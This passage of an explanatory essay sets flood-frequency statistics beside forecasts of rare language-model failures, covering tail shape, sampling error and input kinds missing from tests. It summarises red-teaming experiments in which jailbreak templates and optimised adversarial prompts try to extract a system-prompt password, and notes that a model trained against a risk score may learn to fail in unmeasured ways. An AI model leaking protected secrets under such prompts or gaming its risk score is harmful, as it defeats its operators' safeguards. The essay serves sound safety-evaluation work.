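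The middle half of the estimates for the 1,000-year rainfall spanned 28.6 mm with 10-year pieces, 12.8 mm with 30-year pieces and 6.8 mm with 100-year pieces. Ten times as much data divided the spread by 4.2, somewhat more than the √10 (about 3.2) in the standard-error formula. An estimate of the level from a single record of even 30 or 50 years could be 20% too high or too low.

The 10-year pieces were also biased, with a median estimate that was too low for every return period beyond about 10 years. Averaging many pieces did not help, because most of their errors were in the same direction. Patel and Schneider trace the bias to the shape parameter ξ. When a tail has an upper limit, a short record is unlikely to include values near it, so the fitted limit is too low. For heavy tails, short records tended to produce estimates of the extremes that were too high. The bias in the median mostly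 disappeared once each piece was 30 to 50 years long, though some variables and latitudes needed longer pieces.

The direction of the error depends on the method. A Gumbel-tail line fitted with Weibull plotting positions tends to be too high, whereas a fit that also estimates the shape of a bounded tail tends to be too low. With either method, a developer with several small evaluation sets from the same distribution should pool them before fitting, because averaging separate forecasts reduces the noise but keeps the small-sample bias.

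### The American River at Sacramento

Sacramento, the capital of California, stands where the American River joins the Sacramento River. In 1999, floods threatened more than 400,000 people and $40 billion of property there. The city's main protection is Folsom Dam, about 20 miles upstream. The US Army Corps of Engineers began building it in 1950 and finished it in the mid-1950s, so the designers had only records from before 1950.

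To design Folsom Dam, the Army Corps of Engineers took a large regional flood of 1937, centered it over the American River basin and calculated a peak inflow of 340,000 cubic feet per second (cfs). The dam would reduce this to 115,000 cfs, which the levees downstream could carry. The Corps then used the flood record to estimate the yearly chance of such a flood. Accounts differ. Sullivan (2019), in *The Uneasy Relationship between Folsom Dam and the City of Sacramento*, a talk by a Corps engineer, puts the chance at 1 in 500. *American River flood-control project performance* (2008), an exhibit from a California water hearing, cites documents that put it at 1 in 1,000 during design and 1 in 250 when the dam was built.

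After large floods in 1950 and 1955, the estimate fell to 120 years. More large floods followed in 1964, 1986 and 1997. In February 1986, the inflow reached 250,000 cfs. The dam released 134,000 cfs, more than the levees were designed to carry, partly because its operators had been slow to let water out early in the storm. Studies after that flood put the city's protection well below the 100-year level. Sullivan reports that, on the record from 1905 to 2015, the supposed 1-in-500 event became a 1-in-50 event.

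The Corps' estimate of Sacramento's 100-year flood grew with each revision. Auburn Dam Watch's *Hypothetical Unregulated Flow Estimates*, which a campaign group compiled from official documents, lists the estimated average flow over the worst three days as 142,000 cfs in 1961, 196,000 in 1987 and 215,000 in 1998. The floods of 1986 and 1997 averaged 166,000 and 164,250 cfs over three days. Sacramento therefore had two floods within 11 years that exceeded the 1961 estimate of the 100-year flood, though neither reached the 1998 estimate.

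The 1998 revision meant that the levees no longer protected the city against the 100-year flood. The federal emergency agency redrew its flood maps and restricted building. After objections from several sides, the Corps asked for an independent review, which became the National Research Council's *Improving American River Flood Frequency Analyses* (1999). The reviewing committee used 93 years of measurements and added the period from 1848 to 1904, including an estimate for the great flood of 1862. These are its results for three-day flows:

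| Return period (years) | Estimate (cfs) | 90% confidence interval (cfs) | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72,500 | 60,000 to 88,000 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 185,000 | 131,000 to 257,000 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 230,000 | 154,000 to 338,000 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 299,500 | 184,000 to 475,000 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 360,000 | 206,000 to 607,000 | 2.9 |

The intervals widen steadily with the return period, as the standard-error formula predicts. The lower limit for the 500-year flood is about the same as the best estimate for the 100-year flood, so even 150 years of information can't reliably distinguish the two. Data from nearby rivers helped little. The committee averaged skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution of floods is, across seven rivers, but this reduced the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.21 because the rivers tend to flood in the same years.

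The committee's 100-year flood was 30,000 cfs smaller than the Corps', which might have been enough to lift the building restrictions. The National Research Council warned that if the areas behind the levees were outside the 100-year floodplain, it was "by the thinnest of margins", and that the evidence on each side was about equal. It also pointed out that wrongly excluding the areas could delay flood protection until a catastrophe, while wrongly including them would only limit building unnecessarily.

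Sampling error probably explains only part of Sacramento's falling level of protection. The National Academies' *Identification and Evaluation of Alternatives* (1995) notes that the six largest one-day floods in the record up to 1986 all came in or after 1950. If big floods had been equally likely in every year, the chance of this would be under 1%. That figure overstates the evidence, because analysts chose 1950 after seeing the data. The river may have changed, and the 1999 committee could not tell whether the cause was natural or human.

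The dispute over the levees, however, could have arisen without such a change. The two estimates differ by 30,000 cfs, less than a quarter of the width of the committee's interval. The committee identified the short record as the major source of error in the city's flood estimates, but did not try to quantify the further error from choosing the wrong type of curve.

Sacramento's flood protection has since improved. A second spillway opened at Folsom in 2017, and Sullivan estimates that the chance of a flood overtopping the levees is now about 1 in 300 per year. The local flood agency, SAFCA, has set a goal of 500-year protection.

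### Choosing how many scores to fit

For a fixed k, the standard error grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation ratio. With ten points, each tenfold increase in n adds 0.73σ to it. Extrapolating from 1,000 test inputs to a billion deployment inputs gives a standard error of 5.1σ, so a forecast of frequency is uncertain by a factor of about 160.

Fitting more points reduces the error because √k grows much faster than log k. The table shows the effect on the worked forecast, with 1,000 test inputs and 100,000 in deployment, assuming the line stays the same.

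| Scores fitted, k | Share of the evaluation set | Standard error | Range of p, one standard error either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2σ | 0.0025 to 0.06 |
| 50 | 5% | 1.2σ | 0.0065 to 0.037 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.9σ | 0.008 to 0.03 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.5σ | 0.012 to 0.024 |

The last row gives the most precise forecast, but it relies on the tail's straight line continuing all the way down to the median input. If the line doesn't continue that far, ordinary inputs will tilt it and bias the forecast. Increasing k therefore reduces noise but risks adding bias.

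Schwarzer and Niekum faced this choice when they tested forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic. They had 250 prompts to fit and 2,050 to predict. They used the top 50 scores instead of the top ten, which would give a large error even for a perfectly straight tail. By the formula, this cut the standard error from 1.4σ to 0.9σ. But the top 50 scores are a fifth of the data and include many prompts that are not extreme.

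Theory offers little help in choosing k. Flood analysts face the equivalent problem when they leave out all years below some cutoff, and the National Research Council found that the best cutoff depends on unknown properties of the tail. It recommended using professional judgment and checking how much the result changes with the cutoff. For the American River, the committee tried cutoffs from 5,000 to 35,000 cfs, the highest of which excludes about 70% of years, and the fitted curve barely changed. A developer can run the same check by refitting the line with 10, 20, 50 and 100 scores. If the forecast keeps rising or keeps falling as k grows, that suggests ordinary inputs are distorting the fit.

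A larger evaluation set reduces the noise without this drawback if k grows with it. With 10,000 test inputs, a developer can fit the top 100 scores and still use only the top 1%. The standard error at n = 100,000 then falls from 2.2σ to 0.7σ, whereas keeping k at ten would reduce it only to 1.5σ. With a million test inputs and the top 10,000 scores, the standard error of a forecast for a billion inputs is less than 0.2σ. At that size, sampling error hardly matters, and the forecast's accuracy depends on whether the tail is straight.

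## What if the tail bends beyond the data?

The standard errors above assume a straight tail. If the tail curves, a forecast can be far off even when sampling error is negligible, and the curve may be too slight to notice in the record.

Suppose the yearly floods of two rivers follow generalized extreme value distributions with the same location (100) and scale (30), but one has a Gumbel tail (ξ = 0) and the other a heavy tail (ξ = 0.2).

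| Return period (years) | Gumbel tail | Heavy tail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 111 | under 1% |
| 10 | 168 | 185 | 11% |
| 100 | 238 | 326 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 307 | 547 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 376 | 896 | 138% |

If engineers on the second river assumed the Gumbel tail and built a dam for a 10,000-year flood of 376, a flood of that size would occur about once every 190 years.

In practice the difference is even harder to see, because analysts adjust the location and scale to fit their data. A Gumbel curve with location 97 and scale 39.2 matches the heavy tail exactly at the 2-year and 10-year floods and stays within 3% between them. For the 10,000-year flood, it gives 458, about half the true value.

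The same doubt arises with real records. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) analyzes 35 years of rainfall at the airport of San Juan, Puerto Rico. The estimated shape is 0.24 with a standard error of 0.20, so the record is compatible with a Gumbel tail. Yet replacing the Gumbel curve with the more flexible one raises the estimated 100-year daily rainfall from 232 to 326 mm, and the 1,000-year rainfall from 312 to 609 mm.

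A longer record from Lake Managua in Nicaragua shows the danger more clearly. Its 64 yearly maxima from before Hurricane Mitch in 1998 gave an estimated shape of 0.21, with a standard error of 0.11. The volume of water that Mitch brought had a return period of about 820,000 years under the Gumbel fit and about 900 years under the flexible fit. In an earlier technical report, the Gumbel curve had fitted badly, so its authors discarded the smaller observations until it fitted well.

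### The Venezuelan rainstorm of December 1999

On 15 December 1999, 410 mm of rain fell in one day at Maiquetía airport, on the coast of Venezuela. The storm set off landslides and debris flows that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, note that the rainfall was almost three times the previous daily record, and that simple extreme value methods had given no particular cause for concern.

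They reanalyzed the data from before the storm and changed the method in several ways. Sisson and colleagues list the return period that each version gives for the rainfall of 15 December:

| Method, using only data from before the storm | Return period (years) |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, best-fitting curve | 17,600,000 |
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, Bayesian | 2,170,000 |
| Flexible shape, yearly maxima, best-fitting curve | 4,280 |
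| Flexible shape, yearly maxima, Bayesian | 660 |
| Flexible shape, daily data, Bayesian | 260 |
| Flexible shape, daily data, two seasons, Bayesian | 130 |

Letting the data determine the shape made by far the largest difference, shortening the return period by a factor of about 4,000. The Bayesian versions average the yearly probability over all the curves plausible given the data, instead of using only the best-fitting one. Heavy-tailed curves contribute most to this average. If an analyst gives even odds to a return period of 100 years and one of a million years, the average yearly probability is about 0.5%, or a return period of 200 years.

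The chance of such a day within 50 years is about one in three under the two-season model and about one in 350,000 under the original Gumbel fit.

Coles and Pericchi used only data from before the storm, but they chose their methods knowing what had happened, and every change in the table shortened the return period. Some of the changes have independent support. When Sisson and colleagues let the number of seasons vary, the pre-storm data gave practically no support to a single season and an 87% probability to two. But Sisson and colleagues also concede that their preferred method tends to give cautious answers, which engineers can't always afford to build for. At San Juan, it put the 1,000-year daily rainfall at 1,404 mm, and hydrologists objected that such predictions were physically unrealistic.

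There was also a warning from before the daily record began in 1961. A station near the airport reported 529 mm during floods in February 1951, according to *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020).

The 1999 storm remains exceptional even under a better analysis. Belzile and Davison fitted a flexible tail to the 142 days before the storm with more than 27 mm of rain. They estimated that the largest daily rainfall in 50 years has a median of 148 mm, with a 95% confidence interval of 109 to 247 mm. They then added the storm and the yearly maxima for the 1950s, and corrected for the exaggerated risk that comes from ending a record with its largest event. The storm's 410 mm was still significantly larger than the median 50-year maximum. Without such a correction, adding the storm to the two-season model shortens the storm's estimated return period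 to 70 years, which would make it a typical 50-year maximum.

The shape of the tail was probably only part of the problem. *Dragon-kings* (2012) summarizes an analysis by Süveges and Davison, who also blame the standard models' poor treatment of rain on successive days and attribute the station's extremes to several distinct types of rainfall.

### Klemeš's attack on extrapolated curves

Vít Klemeš, a former chief scientist of Canada's National Hydrology Research Institute, spent decades criticizing extrapolated flood curves, however flexible. In *The Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts* (1989), he argued that a fitted curve is a formula for interpolation. It can summarize the floods in a record, but it contains no information about the weather and terrain that produced them. If two rivers have similar records, one because of melting snow and the other because of thunderstorms,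 the same curve will fit both and give them the same 10,000-year flood, although nothing about snow or thunderstorms suggests that their extreme floods should match. An analyst can even calculate a million-year flood for a small river on an island in Lake Huron, even though the conditions needed to produce it might make the whole island disappear.

In *Statistics and Probability* (1994), Klemeš describes an American expert who asked him for flood data to test a new model and wanted only the numbers. Klemeš made some up, and the model produced a 10,000-year flood of 2.5181, in unknown units, from parameters given to eight decimal places. The expert did find it odd that some of the parameters suggested a small, uniform region and others a large, varied one.

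Klemeš thought that mathematical refinement hid this lack of information. No one can tell from a 20-year record whether a less biased way of fitting the curve makes the estimate of the 100-year flood better or worse. He quoted the statistician Moran, who wrote in 1957 that the difficulty "cannot be overcome by mathematical sleight of hand". In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I* (2000), Klemeš disputed that 50 years of increasingly rigorous theory had made extrapolated tails any more accurate than those engineers used to draw by eye.

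Klemeš did not object to using simple distributions to help make engineering decisions, and he had pioneered their use in reservoir design in Czechoslovakia. He recalls in *Keeping Techniques, Methods and Models in Perspective* (1999) that when a listener in Prague reproached him for turning against his own methods, he answered that he had been doing engineering then and was now lecturing on hydrology.

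He went too far in claiming that nobody can prove an estimate of a 1,000-year flood wrong, even if the dam fails in its sixth year. That is nearly true of one river, though a single storm at Maiquetía was enough to show that the Gumbel fit's estimates were too low. Among 1,000 independent rivers, about one 1,000-year flood should occur each year, and ten a year would show that the estimates were too low.

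Duncan Reed, an independent hydrologist in Britain, responded in *Discussion of "Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions, I and II"* (2002), and Klemeš's *Closure* (2002) followed in the same issue. Reed drew on regional frequency analysis, in which hydrologists pool the records of similar rivers. Pooling answers part of the complaint. Fifty records of 50 years contain up to 2,500 years of data, which makes the shape parameter far less uncertain, though the gain is smaller where rivers flood in the same years, as they do around Sacramento. But pooling doesn't answer Klemeš's main objection, because all the rivers in a region may share a bend that lies beyond the largest flood in any of their records.

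### Why flood tails are often heavy

*Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall* notes that the Gumbel has the thinnest tail of the limiting forms with no upper limit. An analyst who chooses it for a quantity with no upper limit is therefore making the most optimistic choice. Hydrologists have proposed several reasons why real floods might have heavier tails.

The simplest explanation for a heavy tail in river flow is that the rain itself has one, which usually carries over to the river. Multiplying independent light-tailed quantities can also produce a heavy tail, though adding them, as when two tributaries meet, generally does not. For example, let X and Y be independent and exponentially distributed, each with a mean of 1. X exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 cases. The product XY also has a mean of 1, but it exceeds 10 about once in 170 cases, because two values of around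 3.2 are enough.

Hydrologists often describe a flood peak as rainfall multiplied by a runoff coefficient, the share of the rain that reaches the river. In a dry catchment the coefficient rises as the soil fills with water, so floods grow faster than rainfall. But the coefficient can't exceed 1, so once the ground is saturated, floods can grow only as fast as the rain. An analyst who extended the steeper part of the curve would overestimate the largest floods. Mixing different types of flood can also bend the curve.

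The mathematics of these mechanisms is clearer than the evidence from rivers. Estimates of the tail's shape vary erratically between catchments, largely because of sampling error. A short record can make a light tail look heavy if it contains one huge flood, or a heavy tail look light if it contains none. On the River Kamp in Austria, the flood of 2002 was about three times as large as any in the previous 100 years.

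### The curvature term

Forecasters of language-model failures know even less about what produces the tail. They argue for a straight line by analogy with scaling laws and from tests at modest extrapolation ratios. Let q(y) be the score that one input in e^y exceeds, where y is the depth. If the tail is exponential, q is a straight line. If q bends, the straight-line forecast has an error that Schwarzer and Niekum call the curvature term. It is proportional to −q″, the negative of q's second derivative, measured at about the depth of the highest test score.

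If the scores rise faster and faster with depth, q″ is positive and the tail is heavier than exponential. The highest deployment scores then lie above the extended line, so the forecast is too low. If the scores level off, the tail is lighter than exponential and the forecast is too high.

The worked forecast used two measurements, p = 0.000001 for the top 1-in-100 input and p = 0.0001 for the top 1-in-1,000 input. The table extends the same two points in four ways.

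| Number of inputs, n | ψ levels off (ξ = −0.2) | ψ straight | ψ bends upward (ξ = 0.2) | Log odds straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of 0.065 at a million inputs is about 16 times too high if the scores level off. If they bend upward, the riskiest input is likely to succeed more often than not.

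### Straight on which scale?

The last column of the table comes from changing the scale instead of the shape. Log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), run from minus infinity to plus infinity, as ψ does, so a straight line in log odds also gives a valid probability at every n. The two scales nearly agree when p is close to 1 but differ greatly when p is small. For small p, log odds are almost equal to log p, while ψ takes a further logarithm and compresses the differences between tiny probabilities.

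A tail that is straight in log p or log odds therefore bends upward in ψ, and the Gumbel-tail method will underestimate it. A tail that is straight in ψ levels off in log p, so a line fitted to log p will overestimate it. The choice of scale is an assumption about the model's behavior, and two test points aren't enough to check it.

The extreme value theorem doesn't determine which way the tail bends beyond the data. A lognormal variable is the exponential of a normal one, and both belong to the Gumbel class, yet the normal tail levels off and the lognormal tail bends upward. For both, the curvature term becomes small compared with the noise as the evaluation set grows, though it may still matter at the sizes developers use. Schwarzer and Niekum show that power-law and bounded tails are worse because they leave a further error, comparable to the noise, however large the evaluation set is.

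The scale also affects how large an error looks. Schwarzer and Niekum fit the line in ψ but measure errors in log p, which multiplies a small error in ψ by −log p. An error of 0.1 in ψ changes a probability of one in a million by a factor of four, but a probability of 0.5 by only about 7%.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven, which is the dangerous direction for an error. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the evaluation set.

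Jones and colleagues found the opposite tendency with machine-written queries about dangerous substances, so a developer can't assume the error will have the same sign on new data. The WildChat errors may also come partly from rare kinds of prompt that the evaluation sets missed, and on a graph the effect of missing them would look much like a bend in the tail.

Because the curvature depends on the model, training can change it. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned a small model to make the forecast more accurate while changing the model's behavior as little as possible. On 40 new sets of toxic prompts, this cut the overall squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 sets. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of danger, since a model may learn to fail in ways the score doesn't capture.

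### What a good fit can reveal

A bend in the tail can be too small to see in the test data and still change the forecast greatly. In the worked example, the straight and upward-bending curves differ most, within the test data, between the two measured points, by about 0.02 in the score. The third-highest of 1,000 scores, which falls between those points, varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.11. The bend raises the forecast from 0.065 to 0.71, but its effect on the test scores is about a fifth of that standard deviation.

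More data makes the estimate of ξ more precise. If the tail is close to exponential, the standard error of ξ estimated from the top k scores is roughly 1/√k, which is 0.32 for ten scores and 0.1 for 100. A developer therefore needs about 100 tail scores to tell a ξ of 0.2 from zero at two standard errors.

A bend that matters can go undetected even in a very large evaluation set. With a million test inputs and the top 10,000 scores, sampling error hardly affects a forecast for a billion inputs if the tail is exactly straight. But the standard error of the shape parameter ξ is 0.01, so a true value of 0.01 would be almost impossible to tell from zero. That small bend would raise the score at a billion inputs by about 1.4σ, where σ is the scale of the tail. Failures at the forecast level would then be about three times as common as predicted.

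Refitting with different values of k can also show whether the estimated shape drifts as the fit moves further into the tail. Some drift is expected. Belzile and Davison explain that a fit to finite data estimates the shape at the level of the data, not the theorem's limiting shape, so extrapolating far beyond that level "will inevitably be biased".

No check on the existing scores can reveal a bend that begins beyond them. Unlike a hydrologist with a 50-year record, a language-model developer can get more data on demand by running more test inputs. The developer can fit the line to 1,000 inputs and compare it with the scores of another million, which would reveal a large bend anywhere up to about the 1-in-100,000 input. Scores rarer than that are too few to show much, and a forecast for a billion inputs depends on the shape of the tail over the next four orders of magnitude, out to the 1-in-a-billion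 input.

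## What if the worst failures come from a kind of input the test never included?

A tail can also change abruptly where one kind of event takes over from another. Some rivers flood every spring when snow melts and, once in several decades, when a hurricane passes. Nearly all the yearly peaks in the record then come from snowmelt, although hurricanes cause the disasters. Hydrologists call such data mixed populations. A curve fitted to the whole record mostly describes snowmelt, so extending it estimates the size of a very rare snowmelt flood, which may be much smaller than a hurricane flood.

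Suppose a river's yearly snowmelt peaks follow a Gumbel distribution with location 100 and scale 15. In one year out of 40, a hurricane also causes a flood, which peaks at 150 plus an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 100.

| Return period (years) | Snowmelt alone | Snowmelt and hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 134 | 138 |
| 100 | 169 | 242 |
| 1,000 | 204 | 472 |

A 40-year record has a 36% chance of containing no hurricane flood. An analyst with a record that contained none would estimate the 100-year flood at about 169, a level the river reaches about once every 33 years. The curve would fit the data well, and its estimate of the 10-year flood would be only 3% too low.

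### Rivers with more than one kind of flood

Mixed populations are common in the mountains of the western United States. Yu et al. (2022), in *Diverse Physical Processes Drive Upper-Tail Flood Quantiles in the US Mountain West*, sorted the floods of 308 river basins into those from rain, from snowmelt and from rain falling on snow. In 91% of the basins, at least two of these kinds were common. Yu et al. fitted a separate tail to each kind and combined them. If the kinds are independent, the chance that no flood exceeds a level x is the product of the chances for each kind:

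F(x) = F_rain(x) · F_snowmelt(x) · F_rain-on-snow(x)

Fitting a separate curve to each kind of flood generally changed the estimated size of the 10-year flood by less than 5%. But it raised the estimate for the 200-year flood by more than 5% in 57% of the basins, and often by 50% to 150%. On the Gallatin River in Montana, a flow of 300 cubic meters per second has an estimated return period of over 500 years with one curve for all floods, but about 70 years with a separate curve for each kind.

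Snowmelt floods usually have a bounded tail, because the energy available each day limits how fast snow can melt, while rain floods usually have a heavy one. But rain doesn't set the extremes on every river. Snowmelt dominates the tail on the Gallatin, which drains high ground, while rain dominates it on the lower Chiwawa River in Washington State.

Fitting separate curves to the two kinds of flood lowered the estimate of the 200-year flood by more than 5% in 46 basins. Pooling the two kinds can make a sample look more lopsided than either kind is, and a single curve fitted to that sample is then too high. Yu et al. had only 20 to 41 floods of each kind per basin and advise against using their estimates for engineering decisions.

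The Lehigh River in Pennsylvania floods after tropical cyclones, ordinary rain, and rain on snow. In *Addressing Mixed Populations in Flood Frequency Analyses*, Breverman, Bartles and colleagues compared the standard US method with one that treats the three kinds of flood separately. The estimates of the 50- to 100-year floods differed by 9% to 85%, and the separate treatment generally gave the higher estimate. Some of the difference may arise because the two methods also select floods from the record differently.

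Separating out the cyclone floods left Breverman and colleagues with fewer than ten at every gauge but one. With so few, they did not fit a curve and instead took return periods directly from the ranking of the floods. Estimates made this way depend on the length of the record. The flood of August 1955 was the largest in the city of Bethlehem since at least 1786. If it remains the largest for another 200 years, its estimated return period will grow by 200 years, even if the river has not changed.

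Barth, Villarini and White (2019) found smaller effects in *Accounting for mixed populations in flood frequency analysis*, which separated out the floods caused by atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the west coast. The flood curve hardly changed at 34 of the 43 gauges, while its upper tail changed notably at the other nine. But they chose gauges with at least 25 yearly peaks from atmospheric rivers. A single curve has a better chance of describing both kinds of flood when the record holds many examples of each, so these gauges are weak evidence about rivers where one kind is rare or missing.

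The American River, which can flood Sacramento, probably has a mixed flood record too. It drains the Sierra Nevada, where atmospheric rivers cause 30% to 70% of yearly flood peaks, according to *Mixed populations and annual flood frequency estimates in the western United States* (Barth, Villarini and colleagues, 2017).

US federal guidelines still generally assume that similar processes produce each year's largest flood. According to USGS's *Interagency Flood-Typing and Mixed Population Studies*, government hydrologists are now testing ways to classify floods by cause and combine the separate curves.

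### The Ahr valley flood of July 2021

The floods of July 2021 killed more than 180 people in Germany, 134 of them in the valley of the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine. The continuous record at the Altenahr gauge begins only in 1946. *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023) reports that the official estimate of the 100-year flood relied on this record and left out the great floods of 1804 and 1910.

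The highest flow in the gauge record up to 2019 was 236 m³/s, in June 2016. The 2021 flood destroyed the gauge before the water peaked, but high-water marks suggest a flow of 1,000 to 1,200 m³/s. Researchers have used old marks in the same way to estimate flows of about 1,090 m³/s in 1804 and 500 m³/s in 1910.

Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the 74 gauged years, then fitted it again with five historical floods from 1804 to 1920 added. They filled the years without measurements with random draws from the smaller gauged floods, and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times. Neither fit includes the 2021 flood, which they assumed had the same flow as the 1804 flood.

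| | Gauge record, 1946–2019 | With historical floods | 90% confidence interval, with historical floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood (m³/s) | 227 | 315 | 269 to 365 |
| 1,000-year flood (m³/s) | 322 | 609 | 465 to 795 |
| Return period of the 2021 flood (years) | over 100 million | 8,663 | 2,645 to 58,731 |

Including the historical floods raised the estimated shape parameter ξ from 0.06, nearly a Gumbel tail, to 0.26, a heavy tail. The gauged data had shown no sign of the problem, because the first curve fitted them very well.

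The official hazard maps also showed an "extreme" flood, which Vorogushyn and colleagues put at about 286 m³/s. The gauge record alone gives that flow a return period of 419 years, yet the river exceeded it three times between 1804 and 2021. The map for this flood showed little danger to the built-up areas of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, the town where 69 of the 134 victims had lived.

Even a return period of 8,663 years is probably too long. If it were right, the chance of two floods as large as those of 1804 and 2021 within 218 years would be about 1 in 3,000. That calculation overstates the evidence because the period begins and ends with a flood, but Vorogushyn and colleagues also doubt the 8,663-year estimate. Most of the Ahr's yearly peaks come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1910, 2016 and 2021 came in June or July. They suspect a mixed population, in which unusual weather or runoff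 produces the extremes. In that case, the many small winter floods mostly determine the fitted curve, and a flood like that of 2021 could be considerably more likely than the curve implies.

Sediments in the valley also suggest that such floods recur. Researchers led by Christoph Zielhofer of Leipzig University found traces of the 1804, 1910 and 2021 floods and of an unknown one from around the end of the fifth century, according to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft.

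### The arithmetic of a missing kind

Language-model inputs also come in kinds, such as coding questions, requests for medical advice and each family of jailbreak. If a kind makes up a share q of all inputs, a test of m independent inputs contains none of it with probability

(1 − q)^m ≈ e^(−qm)

If a kind of input has a share of 1 in 100,000 and the test has 10,000 inputs, qm is 0.1 and the probability that the test includes none of that kind is about 90%. In 10 million uses after release, the same kind appears about 100 times.

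The effect on a forecast can be enormous. The survival function of the risk score is a weighted sum of those for the common and rare kinds:

S(x) = (1 − q)·S_common(x) + q·S_rare(x)

The earlier worked forecast, based on 1,000 test inputs, was that one input in 2.4 billion would produce the bad behavior at least half the time. Suppose the test missed a kind of jailbreak that makes up one in 100,000 inputs and works half the time. The true frequency is then at least one in 100,000, which is 24,000 times the forecast.

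The test scores could lie on a perfectly straight line without revealing the rare kind of input, because that kind starts to dominate the worst failures only at about the 1-in-100,000 input, and a test of 1,000 inputs reaches only to about the 1-in-1,000 input. Leaving out a kind that is riskier than the rest can only lower the forecast, whereas a single curve fitted to a record containing both kinds of flood can be too high or too low.

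A better forecasting method can't make up for a test that leaves out the kind of input that causes the worst failures. Two models could behave identically on every common kind of input, while one always refuses a rare jailbreak and the other complies half the time. A test without the jailbreak would produce the same scores for both, so any method that uses only those scores would give both the same forecast, which must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

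The argument has one exception, which Schwarzer and Niekum include in their version. Scores on common inputs might help predict scores on rare ones. For example, models that resist mild versions of an attack might also tend to resist severe ones. But a developer would need data on both kinds of input to establish such a pattern.

By the rule of three, a kind of input that is absent from 10,000 random test inputs probably makes up less than 3 in 10,000 of all inputs. It could still appear up to about 3,000 times in 10 million uses, and the rule doesn't limit how badly the model behaves each time.

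### Experiments with rare kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum built two test settings in which this failure would usually occur. In the password game, a system prompt gives a small language model a secret password and instructs the model never to reveal it. Each user prompt is an attempt to extract the password, and the risk score depends on the probability that the model's next token is the password.

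Most of the prompts came from four families of jailbreak templates. Another 0.32% were adversarial prompts, which ended in text that a program had optimized to make this model leak the password. The fit set, which stands in for the evaluation set, had 44 prompts, and the deployment set had 891. By the formula above, about 87% of fit sets contain no adversarial prompt, while at least 94% of deployment sets contain one or more. So the line fitted to the ten highest test scores usually reflects only the template prompts, and the forecast is usually too low.

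The other setting was a simulated grid in which a software agent must reach a goal without stepping into traps. About 0.15% of layouts have many traps, and the rest have none. On average, a fit set of 96 layouts contains 0.15 trap layouts, and a deployment set of 1,920 contains about three. The risk score here was the agent's expected regret, meaning how far, on average, its result falls short of the best possible one.

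Schwarzer and Niekum also tried to correct the forecasts without changing the model. They learned a simple adjustment from other passwords and other sets of layouts, for which they had deployment-scale scores that included the rare kinds. This cut the squared error about sixfold in the grid and by less in the password game, so the typical error shrank by at most a factor of about 2.4. An average adjustment can't show how badly the model will do on the rare inputs of a particular new set. Training the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast worked much better in the password game.

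Leaving a kind of input out of the test matters only if that kind is riskier than the ones included. When Schwarzer and Niekum first ran the password game on a model with 8 billion parameters, the model leaked the password almost every time on many prompts, and the forecast error was small. They had to strengthen the system prompt and generate new adversarial prompts to restore the gap in risk between the missing kind and the rest.

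These experiments demonstrate the mechanism but not how often it occurs in practice, because Schwarzer and Niekum chose the shares to produce it. They defend the choice by arguing that real prompts cover many topics and that harmful ones tend to cluster into kinds of attack.

Schwarzer and Niekum's tests on toxic prompts from WildChat are better evidence about practice, because nobody planted a rare kind of prompt among them. They split the prompts at random, so the fit and deployment sets came from the same distribution, yet the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The models came from two families, and the error showed no clear trend with model size. The forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60 was the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts for that model.

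Eleven errors in the same direction are less conclusive than they seem, because the models had similar training and answered similar prompts. A tail that bends gradually could also explain the errors. A developer could look for the cause by reading the deployment prompts that scored far above the line. If those prompts share a feature that no test prompt had, such as an unusual format or a particular trick, the more likely explanation is that the test left out a kind of input.

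### Would a larger or more varied test solve the problem?

A larger test helps with every kind of input already in the traffic, including kinds nobody has thought of. The table shows how large a random test must be to include a rare kind. One example can alert a developer who examines the highest scores, but fitting a separate tail takes at least ten or so. The last column assumes the 2.5 billion messages a day that ChatGPT received in mid-2025.

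| Share of the kind | Test size for a 95% chance of one example | Test size for ten examples on average | Appearances per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | 25,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 million | 250 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 10 billion | 2.5 |

A random sample of about 1.3 million conversations, the size of OpenAI's deployment simulation, would include about 13 examples of a kind of input that appears in 1 in 100,000 conversations, but probably none of a kind that appears in 1 in 10 million.

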